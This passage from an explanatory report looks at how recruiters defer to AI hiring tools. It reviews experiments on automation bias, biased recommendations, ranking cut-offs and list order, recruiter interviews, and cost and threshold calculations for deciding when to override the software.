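The recruiter can now decide from the score or read the CV. Reading always gives the right answer but takes effort, *C*, measured on the same scale as the chance of a mistake. If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter dislikes reading a CV as much as a 20% risk of getting the decision wrong. A recruiter who doesn't read the CV does best to accept applicants whose *P* is above 0.5 and reject the others. The chance of error is then the smaller of *P* and 1 − *P*, and the recruiter reads the CV only if that chance is greater than *C*. With *C* at 0.2, the recruiter reads when *P* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

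Suppose *a* is 2. The formula then reduces to *P* = *s*, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Used alone, this AI would be right 75% of the time. Of every 100 applicants, 60 score between 0.2 and 0.8, and the recruiter reads those 60 CVs and gets them all right. The AI decides the other 40. Its chance of error on these ranges from 0 to 20% and averages 10%, so it makes four mistakes. Recruiter and AI together are right 96.0% of the time.

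With an *a* of 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time. More of its scores lie near the extremes, so the recruiter reads only 26 CVs in 100 and makes between three and four mistakes on the rest. Joint accuracy is 96.3%, hardly better than with the weaker AI. With an *a* of 1.5, the AI alone would be right only about 65% of the time. The recruiter trusts it so little that they read 90 CVs in 100, and joint accuracy rises to 98.6%.

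An employer that replaced the 65%-accurate AI with the 87.5%-accurate one would therefore get more mistakes. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, though, joint accuracy first falls and then rises. In this example, it is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right roughly 80% of the time.

The recruiter in the model is not being careless, because moving from the 75% AI to the 87.5% one saves them from reading 34 CVs in every 100 with no loss of accuracy. Deference becomes a problem when a mistake harms the employer more than the recruiter. The employer could then try to make reading easier or reward accuracy more. If *C* fell to 0.1, a recruiter with the 87.5% AI would read 41 CVs in 100 instead of 26, and joint accuracy would rise to 98.4%.

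### When reading doesn't settle the matter

All of this assumes that reading a CV always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the same tension would remain if reading were merely helpful. One odd consequence is that algorithm aversion can never make decisions less accurate, because recruiters who distrust the algorithm read more and, by assumption, anyone who reads a CV judges it correctly. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out an overconfident recruiter who overrides a better AI.

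His own recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI. The last column of the table below uses a rounded 72% instead of perfect accuracy. It assumes that recruiters read the same CVs as before, follow their own judgment on each one, and are as accurate on borderline applicants as on others.

| AI alone | CVs read | Joint accuracy if reading is always right | Joint accuracy if reading is right 72% of the time |
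|---|---|---|---|
| About 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 73% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 79% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 89% |

When readers are fallible, the better AI gives better results in every case. A recruiter who knew how fallible they were would also read less often than the table assumes.

Whether deferring without checking does harm therefore depends on what a check can establish. Opening Ruth's original CV would show almost beyond doubt whether the software had lost her longest job. For questions like this, the assumption of perfect reading is close to the truth, and a recruiter who trusts the software too much to look will miss mistakes that are easy to correct. But a recruiter who reads every page of a CV may still judge the candidate's numeracy less accurately than the software does.

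### Unsound advice from software and from a person

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their tool was right. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested how professionals in France respond when they must judge the quality of the advice themselves. The 694 participants came from an online panel, and all helped select staff at work. About half had done so for three years or more, but only 5% regularly used software that recommends candidates, and 63% had never used it.

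Participants read two invented CVs and an advertisement for an HR manager. One candidate matched the advertisement exactly, while the other had less suitable experience, education, language skills and management skills. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the task. One had no recommendation. In the other four, either the head of a recruitment agency or a program called HR Predict recommended the stronger or the weaker candidate. Participants scored both CVs out of ten and chose the one they thought was better.

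Without advice, 36% of participants put the weaker candidate first. When the agency head recommended the weaker candidate, 40% did, which was not clearly different. When the software made the same recommendation, 55% did, so its bad advice changed the choice of roughly one participant in five. The stronger candidate's average score was about half a point higher than the weaker candidate's without advice, but about 0.2 points lower when the software recommended the weaker candidate.

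Correct advice from the software barely improved participants' scores. At least in this task, an employer using such a program would have been harmed by its errors and gained little from its correct recommendations.

Participants rated the agency head as more trustworthy than the software by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale, and by about the same margin when both gave bad advice. Yet they followed the software's bad advice more than the agency head's. They also trusted bad recommendations almost as much as good ones. An HR department that asked its recruiters whether they trusted a new ranking could therefore misjudge how much the ranking influenced them.

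Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux describe this behaviour as typical of automation bias, but they also suggest that participants may have assumed the program had detected something in the CVs that they had missed, and combined that assumption with their own impression. That can be reasonable with real software, but the CVs in the experiment contained nothing hidden. The task was also less clear-cut than it sounds, since more than a third of the professionals preferred the weaker candidate without any prompting. People probably rely on advice more when candidates seem closely matched, although this study didn't vary how closely matched they were.

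Participants who had screened more applications over more years were somewhat more likely to follow the software's bad advice, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). This runs against Dell'Acqua's finding that experienced recruiters tended to rely on their own judgment. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that their participants' expertise came from traditional recruitment and didn't teach them how such software fails. Conscientious participants followed the bad advice less, but those who rated their own assessment as better than the software's followed it more, a result that is hard to explain. These patterns need confirmation because they come from an exploratory analysis for which the paper gives two different sample sizes, 156 and 287.

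### Advice with a racial preference

A single bad recommendation can be visible in the CVs, but a biased pattern is harder to see because each recommendation may look reasonable. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct for such a pattern. The 528 participants were adults living in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, but the researchers didn't select them for it, and some press reports have wrongly described them as recruiters.

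In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any scenario in which a participant chose that person. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and community organisations indicated their race. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner and construction manager to housekeeper and usher.

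Every participant first chose candidates without AI, then completed three scenarios with recommendations from a simulated AI. In one, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In another, it had a moderate racial preference. Wilson and colleagues either modelled this preference on the behaviour of three real language models or reversed it. In the third, the AI's two recommendations were always either only White or only non-White candidates. After the researchers removed scenarios affected by an error in the simulated recommendations, 1,526 remained.

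Participants had to choose three people, so a shortlist without the unqualified candidate always had more people from one group than the other. The table shows the estimated chance that White candidates were the majority.

| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each side | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate preference for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
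| Always White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate preference for non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's preference was moderate, participants' choices did not differ from its rates by a statistically significant amount. When the preference was extreme, they departed from it in 9 to 15% of shortlists. Participants followed the AI whichever direction its preference ran, so the results don't simply reflect prejudices they already had.

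The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI. Anyone who accepted both of its recommended candidates had already decided which group would be in the majority. Because the four candidates were about equally good, accepting those two did not obviously weaken the shortlist, and a careful reader would have found no fault in either CV. Participants saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them balanced, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment is good evidence that people pass on a system's bias when the options seem about equally good. It is weaker evidence of whether they would follow advice that the CVs contradict.

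Thinking poorly of the AI's recommendations only partly protected participants from being influenced by them. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly White shortlist for high-status jobs than when there was no AI. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them barely changed their choices when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but changed them by 49 points on average when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the bias matching the stereotypes was more familiar and so easier to recognise. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring helped predict who would follow the recommendations. These analyses were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after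 making their choices.

The experiment also examined a possible safeguard, an implicit association test, which some participants took before choosing candidates and the rest took afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in speed indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. The order of the tasks also affected choices differently depending on the status of the job, but there was no significant evidence that it changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have made participants think more about stereotypes without making them more critical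 of the software.

### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

In a related experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Those from HR chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right.

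One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. A third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers warned people using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic.

The warning had no detectable effect on deference. Across both professions, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent that discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Before seeing any applicants, German and Italian participants had tended to say they preferred people of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences.

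Equal rates of following can still be low. In an early account of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". If so, they didn't trust the system blindly, but they did fail to adjust their reliance to what they had been told about it. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason is that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, and according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals needed clearer guidelines on when to override a recommendation.

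### Conditions that change how much people defer

Paying more for accuracy is the most obvious step an employer could try, and the least tested. Dell'Acqua offered all his recruiters the same bonus for accuracy, and Gaudeul and colleagues paid the professionals in their experiment for performance whether or not they had AI. Neither experiment compared larger rewards with smaller ones. In Dell'Acqua's model, a larger reward for accuracy would make people read more CVs, but more reading only helps if they can judge what they read.

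The table covers advice that people could have checked. It includes the source of the advice because French professionals reacted very differently to the same recommendation depending on whether it came from a program or a person.

| Condition | Effect on deference | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stated accuracy | More deference. Recruiters followed the 75%, 85% and perfect tools 53%, 74% and 85% of the time | Fairly strong for behaviour, since Dell’Acqua assigned the tools at random, though the instructions also differed in tone. Weak for the claim that better AI leads to worse decisions |
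| More hiring experience | Unclear. Experienced recruiters seemed more independent in one experiment and more easily misled in another | Weak. Dell’Acqua and Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux disagree, and both results are statistically uncertain |
| Greater reward for accuracy | Probably less unchecked deference, if people respond as the model assumes | None from these experiments, which didn't vary the reward |
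| Low perceived quality of the advice | Somewhat less deference, but people still followed advice they called poor | Weak. The analysis by Wilson and colleagues was exploratory, and their participants were not HR professionals |
| Advice from software instead of a person | More deference to unsound advice, despite lower stated trust | Moderate. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux assigned the advice at random to 694 professionals, but each made only one choice |

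## How does pressure for speed limit the chance to disagree?

Participants in the experiments on deference saw every candidate and could have disagreed with the advice, but recruiters often don't get that chance. Dell'Acqua's model describes someone who decides which CVs are worth the effort of reading. When several hundred people apply for each job, the software's settings and the deadline leave the recruiter little to decide. Recruiters can disagree with the software only if they see the candidate and form an opinion that doesn't come from it.

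### How many people apply?

Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, counted an average of 116 applications per opening in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the average was about 254 by August 2026. Employ, another software firm, reported an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, according to HR Dive.

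Other counts are much lower. Workday's median filled job drew 69 applicants in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). iCIMS, another software company, reported an average of 31 per opening in 2026, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*. A few jobs with thousands of applicants raise an average but hardly move a median, which may explain why Workday's number is lower than Greenhouse's. The other differences probably reflect which employers use each product.

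At three minutes per CV, a recruiter could read 31 applications in about an hour and a half and 69 in three and a half hours, while 254 would take nearly 13. But one recruiter usually handles several vacancies, and reading every application for 15 openings at Workday's median of 69 would take about 52 hours. Recruiters now handle 93% more applications and 40% more open jobs than in 2021, in teams that are 14% smaller, according to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*. Gem sells recruiting software too, so it has an interest in describing recruiters as overworked, but the increase in applications also appears in data from Greenhouse, Employ and Workday.

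### What a cut-off removes

In an example in Chief Talent Officer, 600 people apply for one job. Software ranks them, and the hiring manager sees only the top 150. At three minutes per application, this cut-off reduces the reading time from 30 hours to 7.5, but it gives the manager no chance to disagree with the software about the other 450 applicants.

A recruiter who reads only the top 150 of 600 applications can still reject someone in that group who looks weak, but can't rescue anyone ranked lower. Ruth, the payroll manager ranked 140th of 200, would not be considered, because the top quarter of her list ends at 50. The employer's records would also be misleading. Suppose a recruiter who read all 600 applications would have interviewed 40 people, ten of them from below the cut-off. The records would show no disagreement about those ten, because the recruiter never read their applications,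 so a low rate of overrides could be mistaken for proof that recruiter and software agree.

Employers sometimes introduce a cut-off without deliberately choosing one. The article in Chief Talent Officer describes software that first summarises CVs and later ranks them. Then someone restricts the view to the top quarter of candidates because there are too many applications, and later the system starts sending rejection emails. Each change is a small adjustment to the settings, and nobody approves the resulting process as a whole.

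It is unclear how common automatic rejection is. The same article cites a 2022 SHRM survey in which 64% of HR professionals said their tools automatically filtered out unqualified applicants. But Black Enterprise cites a study in which 92% of 25 American recruiters said their systems did not automatically reject CVs for their content, formatting or design. Both findings could be true if most of the filtering relies on eligibility questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work. Twenty-five recruiters are also too few to settle the question.

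A cut-off can arise even when the software excludes nobody. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the recruitment platform micro1, where 34,493 people applied to be a junior web developer. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with an AI interview. About a quarter completed it, and 287 met the platform's standard for a pass. Recruiters could give the 35 places on the shortlist to anyone in the group, but they ignored those who hadn't finished the interview and concentrated on those who had passed. At three minutes each, 287 applications would take about 14 hours to read, and all 25,536 would take more than 1,200.

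Many employers suspect they lose good people this way. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports that in a Greenhouse survey that included 665 recruiters and hiring managers, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. The recruiters were giving an opinion about people they mostly never saw.

For six months, the consultancy West Monroe ran an AI sourcing tool alongside its own manual selection. IT Brew reports that the tool left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, and that the company then worked with the vendor to adjust the algorithm to its reviewers' standards. The test revealed hidden conflicts, but in adjusting the algorithm, West Monroe assumed that its reviewers had been right. To check that assumption, it would have had to compare how both sets of candidates performed.

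### The top of the list gets more attention

Candidates above the cut-off don't all have the same chance of a careful reading. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, measured how much the order of a list affects who makes the shortlist. Their 142 participants were crowdworkers living in Europe, not HR professionals. Each saw lists of 10 or 20 invented candidates for ten jobs and picked one or three people per job. The researchers ordered the lists using ratings from other crowdworkers, who hadn't seen the candidates' names, employers or universities. In some lists, they also moved candidates of European or non-European descent towards the top.

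For five of the jobs, such as web developer and children's nurse, some candidates were clearly stronger than others. Only 18% of the participants' picks came from the bottom half of these lists, as expected, because weaker candidates tended to be there. For the other five, such as driver and warehouse specialist, the researchers had designed all the candidates to be equally suitable. If order made no difference, about half of the picks should have come from the bottom half, but only 31% did. Small differences in the ratings may explain part of the gap, because candidates the raters liked slightly more were usually higher up and may have appealed more to the participants too.

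Participants also picked fewer candidates from the bottom half of the list when they had to click to see full details (22% of picks, compared with 27% when the details were already open). Half the participants read that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants, but this made no detectable difference, so people don't need to trust the software to favour the top of its list.

The effect of order also depended on who was at the top. In the conditions where participants stuck most closely to the top of the list, Fabris and colleagues found that non-European candidates were about 41% less likely to be shortlisted when Europeans ranked higher, but that the two groups did about equally well when non-Europeans ranked higher. Participants were apparently more willing to look past the top candidates when those candidates had foreign names or backgrounds.

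Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do a shorter version of the task. Most read from the top down. Four said neither the order nor the candidates' backgrounds would affect their choice, while five thought position had a strong influence because recruiters have little time. Most assumed the software had sorted the list by years of experience or number of matching skills, but the score combined education, experience and skills. A recruiter who wants experience and believes the list is sorted by experience would stop reading too early.

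The experiment didn't vary time pressure, and its longest list had 20 names. With 150 names and a deadline, the bottom half may get even less attention, but that is a guess. The participants also had no stake in the hire, unlike a recruiter who has to answer to the hiring manager.

### When the software writes the criteria

A recruiter may read Ruth's application carefully and still not disagree with the software if the software also supplied the standards and facts used to judge it. For this reason, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring, for about an hour each. Their jobs ranged from chief executive to recruiter with a year's experience.

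One director of recruitment said that when his team prepares to fill a job, Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation with the hiring manager and picks out themes, which the team uses AI to turn into interview questions and a rubric for scoring candidates. He said the team didn't have to do much beyond that. He also recalled that his recruiters once used a rubric without anyone noticing that its seventh item didn't belong, and the candidates' rankings came out wrong. He still insisted that his company didn't use AI to make "real decisions in hiring".

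Other participants relied on AI for the record of what candidates had said. One recruiter has software summarise every interview and passes the summary to the hiring manager. He said people very rarely read the full transcript, though it is available. Aka and colleagues report that recruiters at micro1 also typically don't open the link to the interview recording and transcript. The micro1 summaries seem to have been sound on basic skills. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a given skill.

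Even good summaries make the two assessments less independent. The recruiter and the system complement each other only if they make different errors. Suppose the AI writes a rubric for the payroll job that doesn't mention replacing the old system, then summarises Ruth's phone call under the rubric's headings. The notes leave out her experience of replacing such a system, so the hiring manager finds nothing special in them and agrees with her low rank. That rank now appears to have the support of two independent assessments, although both missed her experience for the same reason.

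The participants mostly felt in control. One senior recruiter uses an AI agent that screens applicants and approves about 15% of them. She said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to an interview, and she felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to do. Another participant said she didn't need to double-check whom her filter removed, because she trusted it. Being responsible and setting the instructions does give a recruiter some control over the process as a whole, but it doesn't show her the other 85% of applicants, and she can't override a rejection she doesn't know about. Her trust in the bot may be justified, but the interviews include no check on whether its choices were good.

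### Mandates, polished CVs and gut feeling

Many participants had little say in whether to use AI. One said that her company's goals for the following year included using AI to be more productive in every department. Another said the company was asking them to use it. Some also felt pressure from colleagues who were filling jobs faster, or feared that a company without AI would fail. Someone whose manager expects the tool to save time will find it awkward to justify spending that time checking it.

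Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure. Greenhouse's data suggest that the average candidate sends more than three times as many applications as before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*. Participants told Surati and colleagues that many of these applications were irrelevant, and that the relevant ones often repeated the job description so closely that a perfect match had become suspicious. One recruiter treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag".

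A new kind of conflict arises when the software ranks a CV highly because it matches the job description and the recruiter distrusts it for the same reason. The recruiter may be right to suspect that a chatbot was used, but bold type is poor evidence of that, and a person who used a chatbot for the layout may have done everything the CV lists. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. Because this is a percentage of recruiters, it doesn't show how many candidates were wrongly rejected.

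Several participants had gone back to "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", or to judging whether someone would suit the company's culture, which they saw as the part of the job that AI couldn't do. A recruiter can know things about fit with a particular team that an automated ranking doesn't include. But instinct, which some recruiters turn to because CVs have become unreliable, has a poor record too, and one participant acknowledged that it left a lot of room for her own bias. Asking about the work in an interview would be a better way to test a suspicious CV.

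AI sometimes corrected such instincts. One chief executive had been reluctant to hire a woman because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, she did very well in a take-home assessment, and the chief executive hired her. The assessment gave the chief executive a reason to change her mind that didn't depend on trusting ChatGPT.

### Are recruiters losing the ability to disagree?

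Someone can object to a ranking only if they know what a good candidate looks like. Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters who hand the groundwork to AI lose this knowledge or never gain it. One participant, who had ChatGPT write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, said she was "just reading from a prompter" and thought she would know far more if someone trained her properly. A recruiter with a year's experience couldn't think of any tasks she shouldn't give ChatGPT when interviewers asked, though she said she was trying to rely on it less because she never wanted to be unable to work without it.

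Junior recruiters may never have had the skills that "deskilling" implies they are losing. A recruiter who spent years reading CVs by hand can compare a summary with what she would have written, but a junior colleague may have nothing to compare it with. The problem may therefore get worse as experienced recruiters retire, though the interviews took place at a single point in time and didn't test anyone's skill. Some participants had also learned from AI. One can now write Excel formulas by herself, and another uses it to understand the technical jobs she is filling.

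The study gives better evidence of how these things happen than of how often they do. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The participants described their work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The interviewers phrased their questions about loss of skill in a way that made it easier to admit, which may also have encouraged people to report it. Many of the most critical remarks, including those about poor hires and marginal gains, come from one recruiter. Nobody observed the decisions, so the study can't establish whether unchecked AI output led to worse ones.

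### How much time does it save?

Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains in efficiency were marginal, although their participants' views varied. One director said AI saved 60% of the day, and another participant said it helped "massively". Others said it helped a little, or that writing a detailed enough prompt took longer than doing the task. One found it a "time suck" to investigate whether applicants were real. The most critical recruiter said that nobody's placements had "gone through the roof" and that reliance on AI was causing high turnover.

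Few studies have measured recruiters' time, and the results are not very impressive. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters were not noticeably faster with an AI tool than without one. In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment, recruiters took longer to review the interviews that the AI had conducted.

The time it takes to fill a job has hardly changed either. HR Dive reports that it fell from 67.7 days in 2024 to 63.5 in 2025 in Employ's data, and Past the Bots reports that it stayed at around 60 days in Workday's. Hindustan Times cites data from the software company Ashby that show only a slight decline since 2021. These figures aren't a fair test of the software, because scheduling, approvals and waiting for decisions probably take up most of those 60 days. Applications also increased over the same period, so the delays might have been longer without the software.

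The better evidence of a benefit concerns the quality of the shortlist. In their first experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 people who had completed an AI interview to two groups. Recruiters saw a CV and an automated match score for everyone, but a report on the AI interview for only one group. A hiring manager who didn't know which group candidates came from then interviewed those on the shortlists, and passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. In the larger experiment, which had 70 finalists, the gap was 20 percentage points but could have been due to chance.

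The gain came from new information, which applicants spent time providing. Each interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 6,400 people completed one in the larger experiment, spending a total of 3,200 to 4,300 hours competing for 35 places on a shortlist. Aka and colleagues write that the process shifts the burden of screening from firms to applicants. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1. The outcome measured was a hiring manager's verdict, which may not predict job performance.

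Employers still have a good argument for speed. Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, told IT Brew that she gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per job. If the company took two weeks to reply, she said, the best candidates might already have accepted another offer. If a recruiter can spend two hours a day on one vacancy and three minutes on each application, reading 600 applications takes 15 working days and reading 150 takes four. The recruiter who read all 600 would know about every applicant, but some strong candidates would no longer be available.

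The risk of losing good candidates is a strong reason to contact the most promising people quickly, but a weaker reason to reject everyone else at the same time. A recruiter can phone the top ten on Monday and still read further down the list on Thursday. The harm from delay also depends on the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no link between delays and worker quality in low-skilled service work, but a specialist with several offers may accept one within days.

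### What should count as efficient?

An employer that looks only at review time will always prefer the cut-off, which reduces 30 hours to 7.5. A fairer measure would add up four costs for each job it fills:

total cost = review time + rework + poor hires + missed candidates

Rework includes correcting a faulty rubric, rewriting prompts and checking whether applicants exist. If a team spends five hours on these tasks, the net time saved by the cut-off falls from 22.5 hours to 17.5.

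The cost of poor hires can easily outweigh what a cut-off saves in recruiter time. In an invented example, a recruiter's time costs $50 an hour, and a cut-off that leaves 450 applications unread saves $1,125. If a poor hire costs the employer $20,000, that saving disappears once the cut-off raises the chance of a poor hire by about 5.6 percentage points (1,125 divided by 20,000). Slow review may also raise that chance if the best applicants leave, which can favour the cut-off. Reading the other 450 applications is worthwhile only if the recruiter can tell which of those applicants the software has underrated.

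Even poor hires are hard to count, because two measures of them can suggest opposite trends. In Employ's data, the share of new hires still employed after three months fell from 93.9% in 2024 to 84.6% in 2025, which suggests that hiring got worse, yet first-year turnover also fell, from 23.7% to 12.1%, which suggests that it improved. More people apparently left within three months than within a year, so the two figures must cover different groups or define leaving differently. An employer should choose its measure before it buys the software, or it will be tempted to pick whichever figure makes the purchase look better.

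Missed candidates rarely appear in any of these accounts. Nobody complains to the hiring manager about a payroll specialist who never reached the shortlist, and the employer can estimate how many candidates it missed only if someone reads a sample of the applications the software removed.

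## How should an HR team settle a disagreement?

An employer can read a sample of rejected applications whenever it has time, but Ruth's recruiter has to decide this week whether to interview her. Researchers have tested several procedures for settling such disagreements on simulated hiring or forecasting tasks, mostly with students and online participants. Consultants and journalists recommend others that they have not tested. All of these procedures take some effort, and how much is justified depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

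### How good must the odds be?

Suppose that interviewing an unsuitable candidate costs the employer 1 unit, mostly in staff time, and that missing a suitable one costs 5. If *p* is the probability that Ruth is suitable, the expected cost of interviewing her is 1 − *p* and the expected cost of turning her away is 5*p*. Interviewing her is the cheaper choice when

5*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/6

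The recruiter should therefore interview anyone whose chance of being suitable is above about 17%. If missing a suitable candidate were only twice as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, the threshold would be 33%, and if it were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 9%.

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the recruiter and the system disagreed about 34, and the system was right about 22 of them. Overriding the system in every conflict was a bad policy when all mistakes were equally serious. But if the recruiter wanted an interview in all 34 cases and the system didn't, interviewing all 34 would waste 22 interviews, while turning them all away would lose 12 suitable people, which is as bad as wasting 60 interviews. The recruiter should therefore override the ranking every time, even though the system is right nearly twice as often.

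The same reasoning applies to applicants whom the software ranks highly and the recruiter would reject. At the screening stage, the team should normally interview every applicant whom either the recruiter or the software rates highly enough, as long as it has time. If it has ten slots and fifteen applicants whose chances are above 17%, it should pick the ten with the best chances.

Ruth's rank means that 139 people scored higher, but it doesn't give the probability that she is suitable. In a strong pool, she still could be. Suppose the employer has checked past applicants and found that 8% of those ranked about 140th were suitable, which is below the threshold. But the recruiter also knows about the payroll replacement Ruth led. If this experience is three times as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones, her odds rise from 8 to 92 to 24 to 92, or a probability of about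 21%, so she gets an interview. Most employers would have to guess both the 8% and the factor of three, but a colleague can challenge a written guess more easily than a feeling.

A final offer should require a higher chance of success than an interview. If a poor hire costs $20,000, and passing over a suitable person for a decent runner-up costs $5,000, the employer should make the offer only if the chance of success is above 80% (20,000 divided by 25,000). Ruth's unconfirmed account of the project may therefore be enough for an interview but not for an offer.

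### Judging before looking

The recruiter can read the application and record a rating before seeing the score. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment outside HR, used this order because if people see the AI's recommendation first and then agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. An employer would have the same problem counting conflicts if recruiters saw the score first.

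Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested when to show people an automated ranking during a hiring task. In each of five rounds, 122 participants, 71% of them students, listened to recordings of six applicants, about a minute each, and chose one as sales manager. One group saw the ranking before the recordings, a second saw it after making an initial choice, and a third never saw one. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or time. Participants who chose before seeing the ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster.

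The task was too easy to reveal much about accuracy, since nearly everyone picked one of the best applicants by the fourth round. The ranking was also reliable throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether choosing first helps people catch the software's mistakes.

A recruiter can record their confidence along with the rating. In a small analysis outside HR, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This tendency is useful only if people are more confident when they are right, which an employer could check by keeping a record over many decisions.

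### A formula that includes the expert

The recruiter's rating can also go into a fixed formula alongside the software's score. Many of the formulas that outperformed experts in the research by Kuncel and colleagues used ratings from people in this way. If both scores are in standard deviations above or below the average applicant, the formula is

combined score = *w*₁ × software score + *w*₂ × recruiter's rating

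The best weights depend on how well each score predicts performance and how far the two overlap. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between the software's score and later performance, *r*₂ the same for the recruiter's rating, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between the score and the rating. Then

*w*₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

*w*₂ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Suppose the software's validity (*r*₁) is 0.40, the recruiter's (*r*₂) is 0.25, and the correlation between their scores (*r*₁₂) is 0.30. The weights are then 0.36 for the software and 0.14 for the recruiter, and the combined score has a validity of 0.42, slightly better than the software alone. The recruiter's rating helps even though it is the weaker predictor. But if the recruiter sees the software's score first and moves their rating towards it, *r*₁₂ might rise to 0.625 while *r*₂ stays the same. The recruiter's weight would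 then fall to zero. This is a better argument for having recruiters rate candidates before seeing the software's score than anything in the experiment by Langer and colleagues.

Under the formula, Ruth wouldn't get an interview if only the top 20 were invited. Her rank puts her about half a standard deviation below average. Even if the recruiter rates her two standard deviations above average, her combined score is 0.10, while someone ranked 20th with an average rating gets 0.46. The formula also gives the rating the same weight whether it is based on a verified project or a pleasant phone call. A better solution is to add "has replaced a payroll system" as a separate item and score every plausible candidate on it.

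People dislike formulas less when they help design them. *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which 150 and 192 students predicted applicants' first-year university grades. The students were more willing to use a formula whose weights they had chosen than the predictions of a statistical model they couldn't change. But the model's predictions were always more accurate than the students'.

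### Adjusting the score within limits

A third option is to let people change the software's answer, but only by a small amount. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how high school students had done on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The participants were online workers and people in a university laboratory, not HR professionals.

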